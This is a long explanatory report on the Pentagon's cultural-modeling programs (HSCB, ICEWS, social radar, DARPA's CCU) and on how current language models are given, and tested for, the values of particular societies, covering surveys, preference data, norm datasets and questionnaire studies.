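Weak proof of their usefulness may have helped end the programs. In 2009 the House of Representatives told the Pentagon to set up a group of users to advise on the value of the research, and two years later Congress began to cut the budget. The budget documents show the amounts but not the reasons, so this explanation is a guess.

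The managers gave Congress little evidence for judging the program. Officials wrote "N/A" in the space for performance metrics in all six budget documents that give the program's full entries, from 2012 to 2015. They had measures of their own, and the missing metrics don't prove that the program failed. But the Office of the Secretary of Defense's entry for 2014 still lists measuring the software's effect on users' work as a task to be done, and the results for that year do not mention such a measurement.

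Congress added money for ICEWS, the product with the most users and with forecasts that anyone could score. It may have done so because it wanted evidence, but successful lobbying by Lockheed Martin would explain the money equally well, and the documents do not show which it was. ICEWS's scores also made it look better at warning of new crises than it was.

Around 2011 the program's leaders turned to social media and adopted a goal they called "social radar." Mark Maybury, who later became the Air Force's chief scientist, had proposed it in a paper for MITRE. Just as radar detects aircraft, the system would detect attitudes and intentions around the world, mostly from what people posted online.

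MITRE's prototype, MoodMiner, shows how different this was from a cultural model. It calculated the share of words in a text that belonged to certain categories, such as sadness or swearing, then plotted that share over time and looked for dates when the trend changed. If a city's streets were quiet but its people still cursed the government on Twitter, an analyst might conclude that the crisis could flare up again. The software could not explain why people were angry or what would calm them, and it had no data on people who did not post. Officials recognized this second weakness, and in the February 2012 budget the Office of the Secretary of Defense called for research on how well social media represented a society.

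This change helps explain why iSENT, which analyzed social media, was the part of the program that lasted longest. It may also have made the older models easier to give up, since a commander who could watch millions of posts arrive each day might see little reason to pay experts to assign weights to a villager's values. But the change happened inside the program, so it does not explain why the program ended.

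**Academic opposition.** Almost no evidence links the anthropologists' protests to the budget. Officials might not have put such a reason in writing, but the protests also peaked too early, from 2007 to 2009, when the HSCB program was starting up. Their main target was the Human Terrain System. A boycott could not have stopped HSCB, because companies led more than half of its projects and few of its researchers were anthropologists. At most, the dispute may have kept away some people who could have improved the models.

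The program most likely ended because officials needed savings, the wars that had justified it were ending, and no service had a formal stake in it. Better evidence that it was useful might have won it a defender, as perhaps happened with ICEWS. The documents clearly show the budget pressure and the lack of a formal stake, but the only evidence for the rest of this explanation is the timing and the choice of what to keep.

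### "Just starting"

The managers replied that the Pentagon had stopped too early. "A five year investment in Radar would have ended research in 1939," Schmorrow told Pacific Command. Boiney and Foster made the same comparison, using six years and 1940. On this view, the field was new, weak ratings were to be expected, and the Pentagon gave up just before the work would have paid off.

They were right that nobody had tried what the 2006 study recommended. The study called for $441 million for applied research, development and prototypes, but the HSCB program and similar efforts elsewhere in the Pentagon together spent an estimated $275 million to $295 million. Boiney and Foster considered about $50 million a year reasonable for the HSCB program alone, and thought less than $20 million a year was unlikely to achieve much. The program received $16.5 million in its last full year.

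The comparison with radar is less convincing. An engineer testing an early radar set could have a pilot fly past the antenna and see at once whether the aircraft showed up. The engineer could learn from each failure, so more years of work meant more corrections. The developers of a simulated city might wait a year for a result and then have no poll to compare it with. More money could have paid for polls, but not for an agreed theory of how societies work or a way to rerun a war with fewer patrols. The comparison also assumes success, because people remember radar as a technology that worked. Researchers in many other young fields have asked for five more years and had little to show at the end of them.

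Boiney and Foster recommended a new, well-funded program and a center to work on validation, measures of success and the reuse of models. The center was the better idea because it addressed the field's main weakness. MITRE might have gained from both, since it already ran a federally funded research center for the Pentagon and was building its own social radar tools.

### What came after

The services had begun to retreat from cultural modeling before the HSCB program ended. In 2011 the Air Force Office of Scientific Research, which funds basic research, started to shift toward what Boiney and Foster call "more empirical efforts." Its Trust and Influence program studied how people come to trust one another and the machines they work with, and how technology affects them on the battlefield. These questions are much narrower than how a city will react to an occupation, but experiments can answer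 them. For example, a psychologist can give volunteers a robot that makes mistakes and record when they stop relying on it.

Another part of the Air Force's research organization kept working with cultural models but did less as other priorities took over. Schmorrow's planners had expected these organizations to carry on the work. The Army and Navy still had projects on culture in 2013, and DARPA later returned to the subject with research on social norms.

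The Minerva Initiative lasted longest. The Pentagon's policy office led it, and the armed services' research offices managed many of the grants, including studies of violent extremism. Because it paid universities for basic research, it did not need to find military users for software or a program of record to maintain it. That probably protected it from the problem that left the HSCB program with no one to defend it, but it also meant that no commander depended on Minerva's results.

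In March 2025 the Pentagon announced it was ending its social science research. It canceled 91 studies, on subjects including migration, social trends and the effects of climate change, and Minerva's grants ended with them. Officials expected to save more than $30 million in the first year. They said they wanted to spend responsibly and concentrate on battlefield technology, an explanation much like the one their predecessors gave in 2013.

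## How are culturally specific values put into AI systems today?

The Pentagon's modelers wrote a population's values into their programs by hand. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, acquires values through training. Its developers first train it to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. If that text more often calls adult children selfish than sensible for putting a parent in a care home, the model will tend to do the same. The model therefore reflects the people who wrote the text, roughly in proportion to how much they wrote, and English speakers wrote far more than Pashto speakers. The developers then tune the model by giving it examples of good replies, collecting judgments about which of two replies is better, and adjusting it to produce more of what the judges preferred. This adds the judges' own values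 and those in the company's instructions to them.

A developer who wants a model to reflect one society can shape it at any of these stages, or tell the finished model which society to represent. Either way, the developer has to decide how to handle disagreement within that society.

### A country split 60 to 40

Suppose a pollster asks adults in some country whether a grown child should take in a parent who can no longer live alone. Sixty percent say yes and 40 percent say no. A developer could encode this result in three ways:

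| Encoding | What 100 users who ask the question receive |
|---|---|
| Majority answer | 100 replies that say yes |
| 60 to 40 mix | About 60 replies that say yes and 40 that say no |
| Both views | 100 replies explaining that most people say yes, that many say no, and why |

A chatbot that always gives the majority answer is consistent, but two-fifths of the population will never hear their own view from a chatbot that is supposed to share their culture. Varying the answers to match the poll gives researchers what they need to simulate one. But a daughter who wants advice about her father would get an answer at random, and may get the opposite one if she asks again.

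A reply that gives both views would probably help her most, but the developer still has to choose which reasons to include and how much space to give each side. Such a reply also doesn't help when the software has to act. If she tells an AI agent to arrange whatever is customary for her father, the agent has to pick something or ask her.

A national figure can also hide a bigger division. If half the people live in cities and half in the countryside, and 40 percent say yes in the cities but 80 percent in the countryside, the national figure is 60 percent. Most people in the cities would then disagree with the majority answer.

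### Telling a model whom to answer for

The easiest method leaves the model unchanged. A user or developer names a population in the prompt, asks a question, and treats the reply as that population's answer. In *Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2024) told models to answer as an average person born and living in a given country.

An instruction like this tends to produce the majority answer, because it asks for one typical person. To get closer to the real mix of answers, a developer can describe many different people and have the model answer as each one. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Personas-Japan* (2025) supplies invented people for such purposes. Their ages, regions and occupations follow official statistics, and a language model wrote their life stories. The statistics show how many 60-year-old farmers live in a prefecture, but not how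 many of them would take in a parent, so the language model has to fill that in from its training text.

So the values attributed to a population depend on who wrote that text, and for a small country many of those people may be foreigners writing travel guides and news reports. The Army's model of Amarah had a similar weakness, because Americans supplied its residents' beliefs. The person who writes the instruction also influences the answer. "An Iraqi," "a Shia Muslim" and "a nurse from Basra" could all describe the same woman and produce three different answers.

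### Tuning on survey answers

Surveys let the population answer for itself. The World Values Survey has put similar questions to people in dozens of countries since 1981, and Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) used its results in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*. Their method works roughly like this:

1. Write a survey question, its possible answers and the name of a country as a prompt.
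2. Read off the probability that the model gives to each answer.
3. Compare these probabilities with the shares of real respondents who chose each answer.
4. Adjust the model to shrink the gap, and repeat with other questions and countries.

A common measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ p × ln(p / q),

where p is the share of respondents who gave an answer, q is the model's probability for it, and the sum covers all the answers. Suppose the model starts out giving yes a probability of 0.9 in the country split 60 to 40. The gap is

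0.6 × ln(0.6 / 0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 / 0.1) ≈ 0.31.

If training moves the probability to 0.65, the gap falls to about 0.005, and it reaches zero only at 0.6. This method therefore trains the model to match the mix of answers in the survey. A developer who used the same survey but trained on each country's most common answer would get a model that gives the majority answer.

Respondents decide what the culture's values are, but only by answering a questionnaire that somebody else wrote. The questionnaire has no answer for a person who would take in her mother but not her father-in-law. A model could also match the survey percentages perfectly and still handle the daughter's question badly, since those percentages don't specify what to write to her.

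### Collecting preferences in many countries

Another approach is to ask people to judge a model's replies. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk with 21 language models and rate the replies. They linked each rating to a survey of the person who gave it, so other researchers could see which people liked which replies. But the sample averaged 20 people per country, far too few to represent most of the countries, and most of the conversations were in English.

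*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that human preferences vary much more than the replies of many leading models do. Someone who believes that children owe their parents a home may have to choose among four replies that all recommend setting boundaries and looking after oneself. Whichever reply this person picks, the developer learns nothing about the belief.

The project's remedy is negatively correlated sampling, which makes replies in the same set likely to differ. If one reply stresses the daughter's freedom, another is more likely to stress her duty. The researchers found that standard tuning methods learned diverse preferences better from such sets. They used the technique to build *Community Alignment*, an open collection of almost 200,000 comparisons by people in five countries. Several people judged the same prompts, so the collection records their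 disagreements. They also explained their choices in their own words, which could help researchers tell whether someone rejected a reply for its values or its length.

What happens to those disagreements depends on the tuning. Suppose 60 percent of judges prefer a reply that says yes and 40 percent prefer one that says no. A standard method gives each reply a score r, chosen so that

share preferring yes = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_yes − r_no)).

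A share of 0.6 gives a difference in scores of about 0.41. The developer then tunes the model to produce replies with high scores, with a penalty for moving away from its original behavior. If the model was equally likely to produce either reply at the start, the odds of yes in theory become 1.5 to the power 1/β, where β is the strength of the penalty. The model then outputs yes 60 percent of the time when β is 1, but 98 percent of the time (odds of about 58 to 1) when β is 0.1, a common setting in some methods.

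An ordinary setting can therefore erase a disagreement that collectors carefully recorded. The developer can avoid this by tuning separate versions for different groups, or by rewarding replies that both sides find acceptable. The people who judged the replies supply the values, but the developer decides whether the minority's judgments affect the finished model.

### Building collections of norms

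A norm collection is a set of rules of conduct, such as offering food to a guest, usually with examples of people following and breaking them. It is closer to the catalog of offenses in NonKin Village, the Pennsylvania team's simulated Afghan village. Developers can train a model on the collection or have the software look up relevant rules before it replies.

To build a dataset of cultural norms, researchers choose categories of norm, collect or stage conversations, and ask annotators to label each remark. *MINDS* (2025) did this for 31 conversations that mixed Mandarin or Spanish with English. Annotators marked the category of norm in each turn and whether the speaker followed the norm, and the final labels reflect their consensus. Software then retrieves norms to help it judge new remarks.

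Here, researchers choose the categories and annotators apply them. Consensus gives a program a clear label to learn from, but it reduces disagreement among annotators to a single answer, much as the majority encoding does. *SADAS* (2024), an assistant meant to repair breaches of etiquette in bilingual conversation, sorted behavior into seven categories of norm plus "other," which is the best available label for a remark that offends people for an unlisted reason.

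### Computational Cultural Understanding

The Pentagon returned to modeling culture in April 2021, eight years after the HSCB program closed, when DARPA asked for proposals for a program on norms called Computational Cultural Understanding (CCU). The program's managers wanted software that could listen to a conversation between an American and a foreigner, detect a misunderstanding, and suggest what to say next.

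DARPA's *Computational Cultural Understanding (CCU)* (2021), the program's call for proposals, names civil affairs and military information support units as intended users, and HSCB had also built tools for both. The call warns that miscommunication can derail negotiations and even contribute to war. In *Computational Cultural Understanding (CCU)*, the program's manager, Corvey (2021), promised "just-in-time dialogue assistance to foot soldiers" as well as help for analysts and mission planners. Human interpreters already gave this kind of advice, but they needed long training and were not always available.

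CCU had a much narrower goal than the earlier programs. A simulated city had to forecast what thousands of people would do over a year, while a dialogue assistant has to detect when someone in a conversation has taken offense. That person's expression and next sentence give some evidence of whether the software was right, so its developers could test it far more often. IARPA's *Socio-cultural Content in Language (SCIL) Program* had already tried to identify the social goals and characteristics of groups from how their members talked.

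Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA picks SRI International to develop natural language computer processing* (2022) reports that the research institute SRI received a three-year, $10 million contract. Columbia University's *Computational Cultural Understanding* describes a team that worked on discovering norms, recognizing emotions across cultures, and spotting the changes that make a conversation fail.

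By the end of the program, the device was to run on a smartphone without an internet connection, taking in sound and pictures from wearable equipment such as smart glasses. The equipment would monitor both the American operator and the foreigner, since the operator's own expression might be causing the trouble.

**Discovering norms.** DARPA wanted software that would find norms in unlabeled recordings, without researchers typing in rules, and that would need little or no training data from a new culture. In its call for proposals, it suggested grouping similar behavior by statistical methods, combining neural networks with symbolic rules, and using findings from psychology and sociology. It also required the software to treat negative emotions as a possible sign of a broken norm. For example, if people's faces fall whenever a visitor talks business before tea, the visitor may be breaking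 a norm.

Fung, Charkaborty and colleagues (2022), in *NORMSAGE*, used language models for this. About four-fifths of their text came from CCU's Mandarin messages, phone calls and online videos, and most of the rest from English-language television. For each short stretch of dialogue, their system took these steps:

1. It asked GPT-3, an early large language model, which social norms the conversation revealed.
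2. It asked GPT-3 whether each proposed norm was correct, and divided the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no." It dropped norms that scored below 0.7.
3. It asked whether the conversation supported the norm, contradicted it or had nothing to do with it, and dropped norms that seemed irrelevant.
4. It removed near-duplicates and stored the rest, more than 20,000 in all, with explanations.

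For example, a norm with a probability of 0.6 for "yes" and 0.2 for "no" scores 0.75 and stays. But the threshold can exclude contested norms. If GPT-3's probabilities matched opinion in the country, and that opinion were split 60 to 40, the duty to take in a parent would score 0.6 and its opposite 0.4. The system would discard both, leaving the collection with no norm on a question that divides the country.

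Human raters counted the fullest version's output among the best for 70 percent of the dialogues, compared with 26 percent for GPT-3 without the checks or the added guidance on how to word a norm. In another test, raters saw pairs of contrasting norms with the culture names removed and matched the norms to the right cultures about 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected from guessing.

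That second result is hard to interpret, because a stereotype is also easy to match to its culture. The collection's entry that Pakistani couples may not meet before their wedding day came from *Citizen Khan*, a British television comedy. The rule that a host in India should offer food even to guests who decline came from *Outsourced*, which is about an American salesman who goes to India. Both statements may be true of some families, but the evidence came from scriptwriters in other countries, and the model that proposed the norms also checked them. Albro's complaint that Pentagon software returned its users' own assumptions applies fairly well here.

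*LLM-Human Pipeline for Cultural Context Grounding of Conversations* (2024) gave people a larger role. Software grouped similar descriptions of norms, and cultural experts picked five to ten closely related ones to define a general "norm concept." Each concept specified the setting where the norm applies, what breaking it looks like, and the roles of the people involved. The software then added similar descriptions to each concept, and the process began again with the rest. Experts could therefore create categories after seeing the material, which some Human Terrain teams' fixed questionnaires did not allow. The experts still decided which differences between descriptions were minor enough to ignore.

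The program was meant to need only a few examples from a new culture, but testing it required a great many. DARPA planned for about 50,000 documents in each language, a fifth of them labeled by annotators. Three-quarters of the documents were to be videos of at least five minutes, or more than 3,000 hours of footage per language. All had to show people in conversation, and at least half had to contain a change in the participants' norms or emotions. This was a change of priorities from the HSCB program, where few projects had dealt with data.

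**Testing the norms.** The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the evaluations. According to *Computational Cultural Understanding Program Evaluation Plan for Eval3* (Tong, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024), the last round, in January 2025, covered Mandarin, Spanish, Russian, Japanese, Korean and Turkish. The plan used Merriam-Webster's definition of a norm, "a principle of right action binding upon the members of a group," and the Linguistic Data Consortium, which supplied the data, defined the particular norms.

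The consortium gave the research teams labeled examples of some norms and kept others hidden. Each team could also propose up to five norms that its software had found by itself. The software then went through new conversations and marked where a norm applied and whether the speaker followed or broke it, with a confidence level for each judgment. The consortium revealed the hidden norms only afterward, and each team declared which of its discoveries matched them. Human reviewers checked a selection of the results.

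The hidden norms made this a much better test than asking experts whether a model looked plausible, but it had two weaknesses. First, software that discovered a real norm outside the consortium's list and the team's own five received neither credit nor a penalty, so the test was little use for judging the unexpected discoveries DARPA had hoped for. Second, the main score was precision, so a program that marked 20 apologies and got 18 right would score 90 percent even if the conversations contained 200. NIST planned to measure recall, the share of all actual cases that a program found, only on a small set of fully labeled documents.

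For emotions, three annotators labeled every segment independently. They chose among eight emotions, including joy, fear and disgust, and rated how positive and how intense the feeling was, each on a scale from 1 to 1,000. NIST planned to try several ways of combining the three sets of labels. Keeping all three sets preserved evidence that people who hear the same sentence may disagree about whether the speaker is angry.

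In the live trials of the CCU assistant, an American with no knowledge of the language or culture worked through a scenario with a native speaker. The American had one of three kinds of help: a human interpreter who knew the culture, machine translation with the assistant, or machine translation alone. An observer judged how much of the task the pair had completed, and the participants filled in a questionnaire.

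The baseline for the assistant was machine translation alone. The published ICEWS scores had no baseline of this kind. If the assistant did no better than machine translation, its cultural advice had added nothing. DARPA wanted the assistant to succeed about as often as human interpreters by the end of the program.

The planned trials were small, though, with about ten scenarios in each language and three people in each role. Suppose they produced 30 conversations with translation alone and 30 with the assistant, and pairs completed the task in 18 of the first group and 22 of the second. An improvement of that size could easily be due to chance.

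The public record does not show whether the assistant came close to matching a human interpreter. NIST's *DARPA Computational Cultural Understanding (CCU) Program* (2023), a page last updated in August 2026, describes the six rounds of evaluation without giving scores. DARPA's *CCU* describes the program's aims but reports no results or handover to a military user. NIST's *Computational Cultural Understanding Open Evaluation (OpenCCU)* (2023) announced a smaller competition for outside researchers to detect norms in Mandarin videos.

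As with ICEWS, CCU's most useful legacy may be its data. *CLUE* (Wu, Wu and Goldwasser, 2026) used 2,568 labeled examples from the program's Mandarin chats to train a small language model, Qwen3.5-9B. The model was first trained on examples of reasoning that quoted the conversation. It was then rewarded for correct labels and for each new inference that a quotation supported, with a larger model as judge. In one chat, the untrained model labeled an exclamation about an extravagant gift as anger. The trained model's reasoning took into account that the speaker had used the same words playfully before, and it correctly labeled the emotion as surprise.

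The scores below combine precision and recall, and 100 is perfect. A dialogue act is what a remark does, such as asking or apologizing.

| Task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Norm violations, CCU Mandarin | 89.3 | 98.2 |
| Emotions, CCU Mandarin | 43.5 | 64.8 |
| Emotions, CCU Japanese | 45.6 | 66.5 |
| Dialogue acts, another Chinese collection | 52.4 | 47.4 |

The improvement in Japanese is the most interesting result, because the training examples were all in Mandarin and DARPA had asked for emotion recognition that carries over to a culture without labeled examples. Most of the gain on norm violations came in the first stage, when the examples of reasoning that quoted the conversation raised the score to 96.3. Further training that rewarded only correct labels raised it to 98.0, and adding a reward for supported inferences made almost no difference. That added reward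 helped more with emotions, raising scores by about four points in both Mandarin and Japanese.

A score of 98 means that the model's labels nearly always matched those of CCU's annotators on whether somebody in a chat had broken a norm. It does not mean that 98 percent of Chinese people would agree with the annotators. If the annotators considered a blunt refusal rude but younger speakers found it normal, the model would learn the annotators' view and score well for matching it.

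### National models and written rules

Governments and developers can also write down the values they want as rules. They then choose training text, often adding more in local languages, tune the model on replies that follow the rules, and test whether its replies do too.

Two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing center released Apertus, a language model trained on text in more than 1,000 languages, in 2025. For controversial questions, its developers had another language model score possible replies by how well they followed a Swiss AI Charter, which drew on national traditions such as neutrality and consensus. Under a charter that values consensus, a reply that presents both views scores higher than one that gives only the majority answer. But a small group of researchers wrote the charter and relied on a language model to interpret it.

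China's 2023 measures on generative AI require every chatbot service offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values." A 2024 technical document made this requirement measurable. A company needed a bank of at least 500 questions that its model should refuse to answer and another 500 that it should not refuse. The model had to refuse at least 95 percent of the first set and no more than 5 percent of the second. A national standard for such security checks took effect in November 2025.

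A fourth way to handle the country's 60 to 40 split is for the model to refuse to answer, which hides the disagreement completely. The question about aging parents would probably not be on a list of forbidden subjects. If a political question is on the list, the model may respond the same way whether the public splits 60 to 40 or 95 to 5, because the government has already decided what the model should do.

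Private companies write such rules too, usually for users all over the world. OpenAI's *Model Spec* describes how its models should behave, including on subjects about which people disagree. In 2025 the company asked more than 1,000 people in various countries to judge sample replies, and compared their judgments with its rules. It changed some of the rules as a result and declined to change others. The participants served as advisers, as village elders might have done for a careful modeler, and OpenAI made the final decision.

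## Do tests show that AI systems hold the intended cultural values?

Developers who try to give a model one society's values need to check whether it worked. Most researchers do this by asking the model questions that pollsters have already asked in many countries and seeing which country's answers it comes closest to. A close match counts as cultural alignment, the degree to which an AI system's answers or conduct match the values of a named population.

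Questionnaire studies have repeatedly found that models tend to give typically Western answers when they aren't told to represent a particular country. Questionnaires have been much less useful for showing that a model holds a particular country's values or will act on them.

### Measuring the distance

*The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) includes a typical question. The model must think of an ideal job and rate how important it is that family and friends respect it, from 1 (utmost importance) to 5 (very little or none). It must reply with only a number.

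Researchers convert the answers to a scale from 0 to 1 and compute a distance. A common one is the mean squared difference,

D = (1/n) × Σ (m − h)²,

where m is the model's average answer to a question, h is the country's average and n is the number of questions. An invented case with three questions looks like this:

| Question | Country | Model | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of God | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
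| Trust in other people | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.01 |
| Pride in nationality | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.01 |

The squared differences add up to 0.11, so D is about 0.037. For comparison, Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, calculated a distance of 0.009 between the United States and Britain and 0.069 between Germany and Iran. The invented model is about four times as far from its country as the United States is from Britain, and about half as far as Germany is from Iran.

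An average can hide how much people disagree. If half a country answers 1 on a ten-point scale and the other half answers 10, the average is 5.5. On a test that compares only averages, a model that alternates between 5 and 6 would get a perfect score, though nobody in the country gave either answer.

Libovický also found that the distance depends heavily on how the researcher runs the model. One small Mistral model came within 0.022 of American opinion when it reasoned before answering and the software sampled many replies. When the software always chose the most likely next word, the distance rose to 0.188, which is greater than the distance between Americans and Iranians.

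The Mistral setup that matched American averages so well combined its answers in ways that Americans do not. People's opinions are correlated. For example, someone who wants religion to play a larger role in society is also more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický compared these patterns across pairs of countries and got distances from 0.64 to 0.95. The Mistral setup was 1.62 away from the American pattern.

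### Changing the format

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested how much such results depend on how researchers ask the questions. They used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. Newer models have since replaced all five.

Researchers gave five models 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They then reversed the order of the options, or had the models reply with the words of an option instead of its number. Neither change affects what a question means, but all five models changed their answers significantly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the countries' answers had a standard deviation of 0.114, and the change of format often shifted a model's answers by more than that. The researchers did not give the reversed questionnaire to people, who can also be swayed by the order of options, so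 the experiment does not show how much worse the models are than people.

The team also looked for values that the models might show without being asked about them. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism, and the models rated which letter they preferred. Some apparent values were much steadier than others. Asking for reasons before the rating had an effect of 0.77 on preferences between long-term and short-term thinking, but only 0.015 on preferences about hierarchy.

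Researchers often test a few topics and then describe a model's culture as a whole. To check whether a few topics are enough, Khan and colleagues had the models answer for 65 countries and grouped the countries by their scores on six cultural scales. Groupings based on only one or two of the scales were hardly closer to the full grouping than chance, both in the models' answers and in real survey data. A few scales are therefore a poor guide to the rest of a culture.

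The models also did badly when told to answer as people from a given country. With a standard instruction, their answers differed from people's answers by an average of 6.14 times as much as countries' answers differed from one another. A prompt that the team optimized on half of the questions cut this ratio to 1.94. Even then, a researcher studying what Jordanians think would usually have done better to ask people in one of the other 14 countries. The comparison may exaggerate the gap somewhat, because a national average can fall anywhere on a scale, while a model has to pick one of the options.

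In their last experiment, Khan and colleagues re-examined a well-known claim by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries more than lives in others. They got a similar result when the model had to choose a side. When they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time, for every pair among 11 countries. It is hard to say which result is closer to the truth. The forced choice may create a preference that the model doesn't otherwise have, but the neutral answer may be a polite reply that the model learned in training and would not act on if it had to ration medicine.

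Khan and colleagues recommended that researchers publish their plans before running such a test, so that nobody can try several formats and report only the one with the most striking result. They did not conclude that the tests are worthless.

### What newer tests found

In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) put ten standard survey questions to 12 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, and varied the random seed and the wording of the instructions. They divided the resulting variation in a model's answers by the variation among the 12 models. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 combinations of model and question, which means that the noise was larger than the differences a researcher is trying to detect.

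Among the newer models, GPT-4o failed on six of the ten questions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on only one, although the test could not capture random variation in Claude's answers. Claude also changed its answer about whether homosexuality is justifiable in 25 of 29 rewordings of the question. Even a fairly steady model can fail the test if all the models give nearly the same answer.

The same experiment confirmed the Western lean by placing models on a well-known map of world values, one axis of which runs from concern with survival to self-expression. All ten models that the team could place fell in the self-expression half, including four from Chinese developers. But a friendly or combative tone in the instructions could move a model by up to 2.4 units, the distance between some countries. Researchers can therefore say with some confidence which half of the map a model is in, but not which country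 it is closest to.

The team could not place AceGPT, which its developers had tuned on Arabic text, because it refused to answer when asked about national pride. All the questions were in English, so the experiment does not show how AceGPT would respond to questions in Arabic.

Some researchers who build these measures accept that scores vary but argue that comparisons between models can still be reliable. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models 224 short situations, each with two reasonable courses of action, one more secular or more favorable to personal freedom and equality than the other. The models picked that option 80 percent of the time when judging someone else's behavior but only 57 percent when acting for a user. The ranking of the models changed much less. Rankings agreed across roles, topics, languages and sampling settings more than chance would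 explain, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role.

The middle of the ranking was less steady, and one Russian model moved from 19th place to fourth. Didenko and colleagues also did not test rewordings or give the situations to people, so their benchmark can compare two models but cannot match either to a country. In 129 of the 141 situations where the team could classify the options automatically, the more secular or freedom-minded option came second. A model that tended to pick the second option would therefore look secular and freedom-minded whatever the situation.

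Asseri and Asseri (2026), in *Calibrated to Whom?*, report a clearer success. They collected 288,000 answers from JEV, a model that gives a probability for each option and writes no text. They described a Saudi or an American respondent, asked in English and Arabic, and phrased the request in eight ways. With all eight phrasings, the answers for Saudis differed from those for Americans in the direction that published national scores predict. Predicting the direction of a difference between two countries is easier than predicting its size, but many users need this kind of comparison.

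### From the questionnaire to the conversation

Even consistent questionnaire answers would be of little use if they did not predict what a model tells users. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested this on eight open models from the Gemma, Qwen and GPT-OSS families. They ranked each model's values once from standard questionnaires about ten basic values, such as security, tradition and achievement, and once from how likely the model was to write particular replies to 104 real requests for help or advice. Each request had five possible replies that earlier research had linked to particular values.

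Two versions of the questionnaire gave similar rankings, with an average correlation of 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement. The correlation between the questionnaires and the replies was only about 0.3. The team found that the two measures were related in people, whose questionnaire answers helped predict which replies they identified with.

The gap probably exists because a questionnaire's purpose is easy to recognize, so a model that recognizes a question about kindness can give the answer its training rewarded. The models could usually identify which value a question was about but could hardly ever identify which value a reply expressed. When the team rewrote the questions to make their purpose less obvious, the models' answers became less consistent, though this effect was clearer for personality than for values.

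The replies in this experiment were written in advance, so it does not show what the models would have written freely. However, other tests support the same conclusion. *STONIC* (2026) compared 35 model configurations through ratings, choices and free responses. In the 14 cases where the correlation between a model's questionnaire answers and its free text could be calculated, Didenko and colleagues report that it was typically 0.04, or almost zero. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) asked six models about 12 cultures and 11 topics, and found substantial gaps between the values they stated and the actions they chose. For example, in a scenario about health in Nigeria, a model rejected social power as a value and then picked an action that expressed it.

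A model's preferences also depend on its task. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models in five settings and found substantial shifts with the kind of work, such as writing a news article or a video script. A company that tests its chatbot's values in conversation may therefore learn little about the values the same model shows when writing news articles.

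*Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) turned survey questions into dilemmas, such as a workplace decision about religion. For most of the values it covered, the models' direct survey answers significantly predicted their choices in the dilemmas. Scenarios are therefore a reasonable substitute for a questionnaire, though a choice between two prepared actions is still easier to score than a long conversation.

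People are not very predictable either. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, recruited more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Participants filled in a values questionnaire, then chose realistic situations and ranked the values that mattered in each. Their questionnaire answers correctly predicted which of two values they would rank higher about 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. For example, someone can rate tradition above independence in general and still tell a nephew to choose his own career. The team used a language model to match the values in the situations to those in the questionnaire, which may have added errors, but the result suggests that a values questionnaire is a weak guide to particular decisions even when people answer it.

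### "Answer as a person from Egypt"

*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of telling a model which country matters, using 101 questions from the World Values Survey and 13 combinations of language and country. The table shows how far each prompt moved the models' answers toward those of real respondents, from a starting distance of between 0.31 and 0.37. A negative number means the prompt made the match worse.

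| Model | Local language only | User's country named | Answer as a person from there | Predict such a person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Asking in the local language did not help three of the four models. Naming the country usually helped, and asking for a prediction generally worked better than asking the model to play a part. Gains were largest on religion, gender roles and work, and small on democracy and trust in institutions. Outsiders would probably also find the first three subjects easier, since they are more likely to know that Egyptians are religious than how much Egyptians trust their courts.

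Even the best prompt left most of the gap between the models' answers and the population's. Part of the remaining gap was unavoidable because the researchers compared a model's single answer to each question with the answers of a whole population. In a country where 60 percent of people answer yes to a question about aging parents and 40 percent answer no, a model that answers yes is 0.4 away from the population, and no single answer can be closer. A low score may therefore reflect disagreement within the country as much as bias in the model.

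Asking a model the same question many times could in principle reproduce the split, but the answers tend to vary too little. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) found that answers for a "typical person" fell among those of Catholic European countries, and that simulated people within a country differed from one another far less than real ones do. Models also understate differences between countries. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' versions of 20 countries all clustered near the middle of nearly every scale. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) reached a similar conclusion by comparing models with 25,422 people in 90 societies. About 70 percent of those people were students, so they did not fully represent their countries, but their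 answers on religion and personal freedom correlated well with national surveys.

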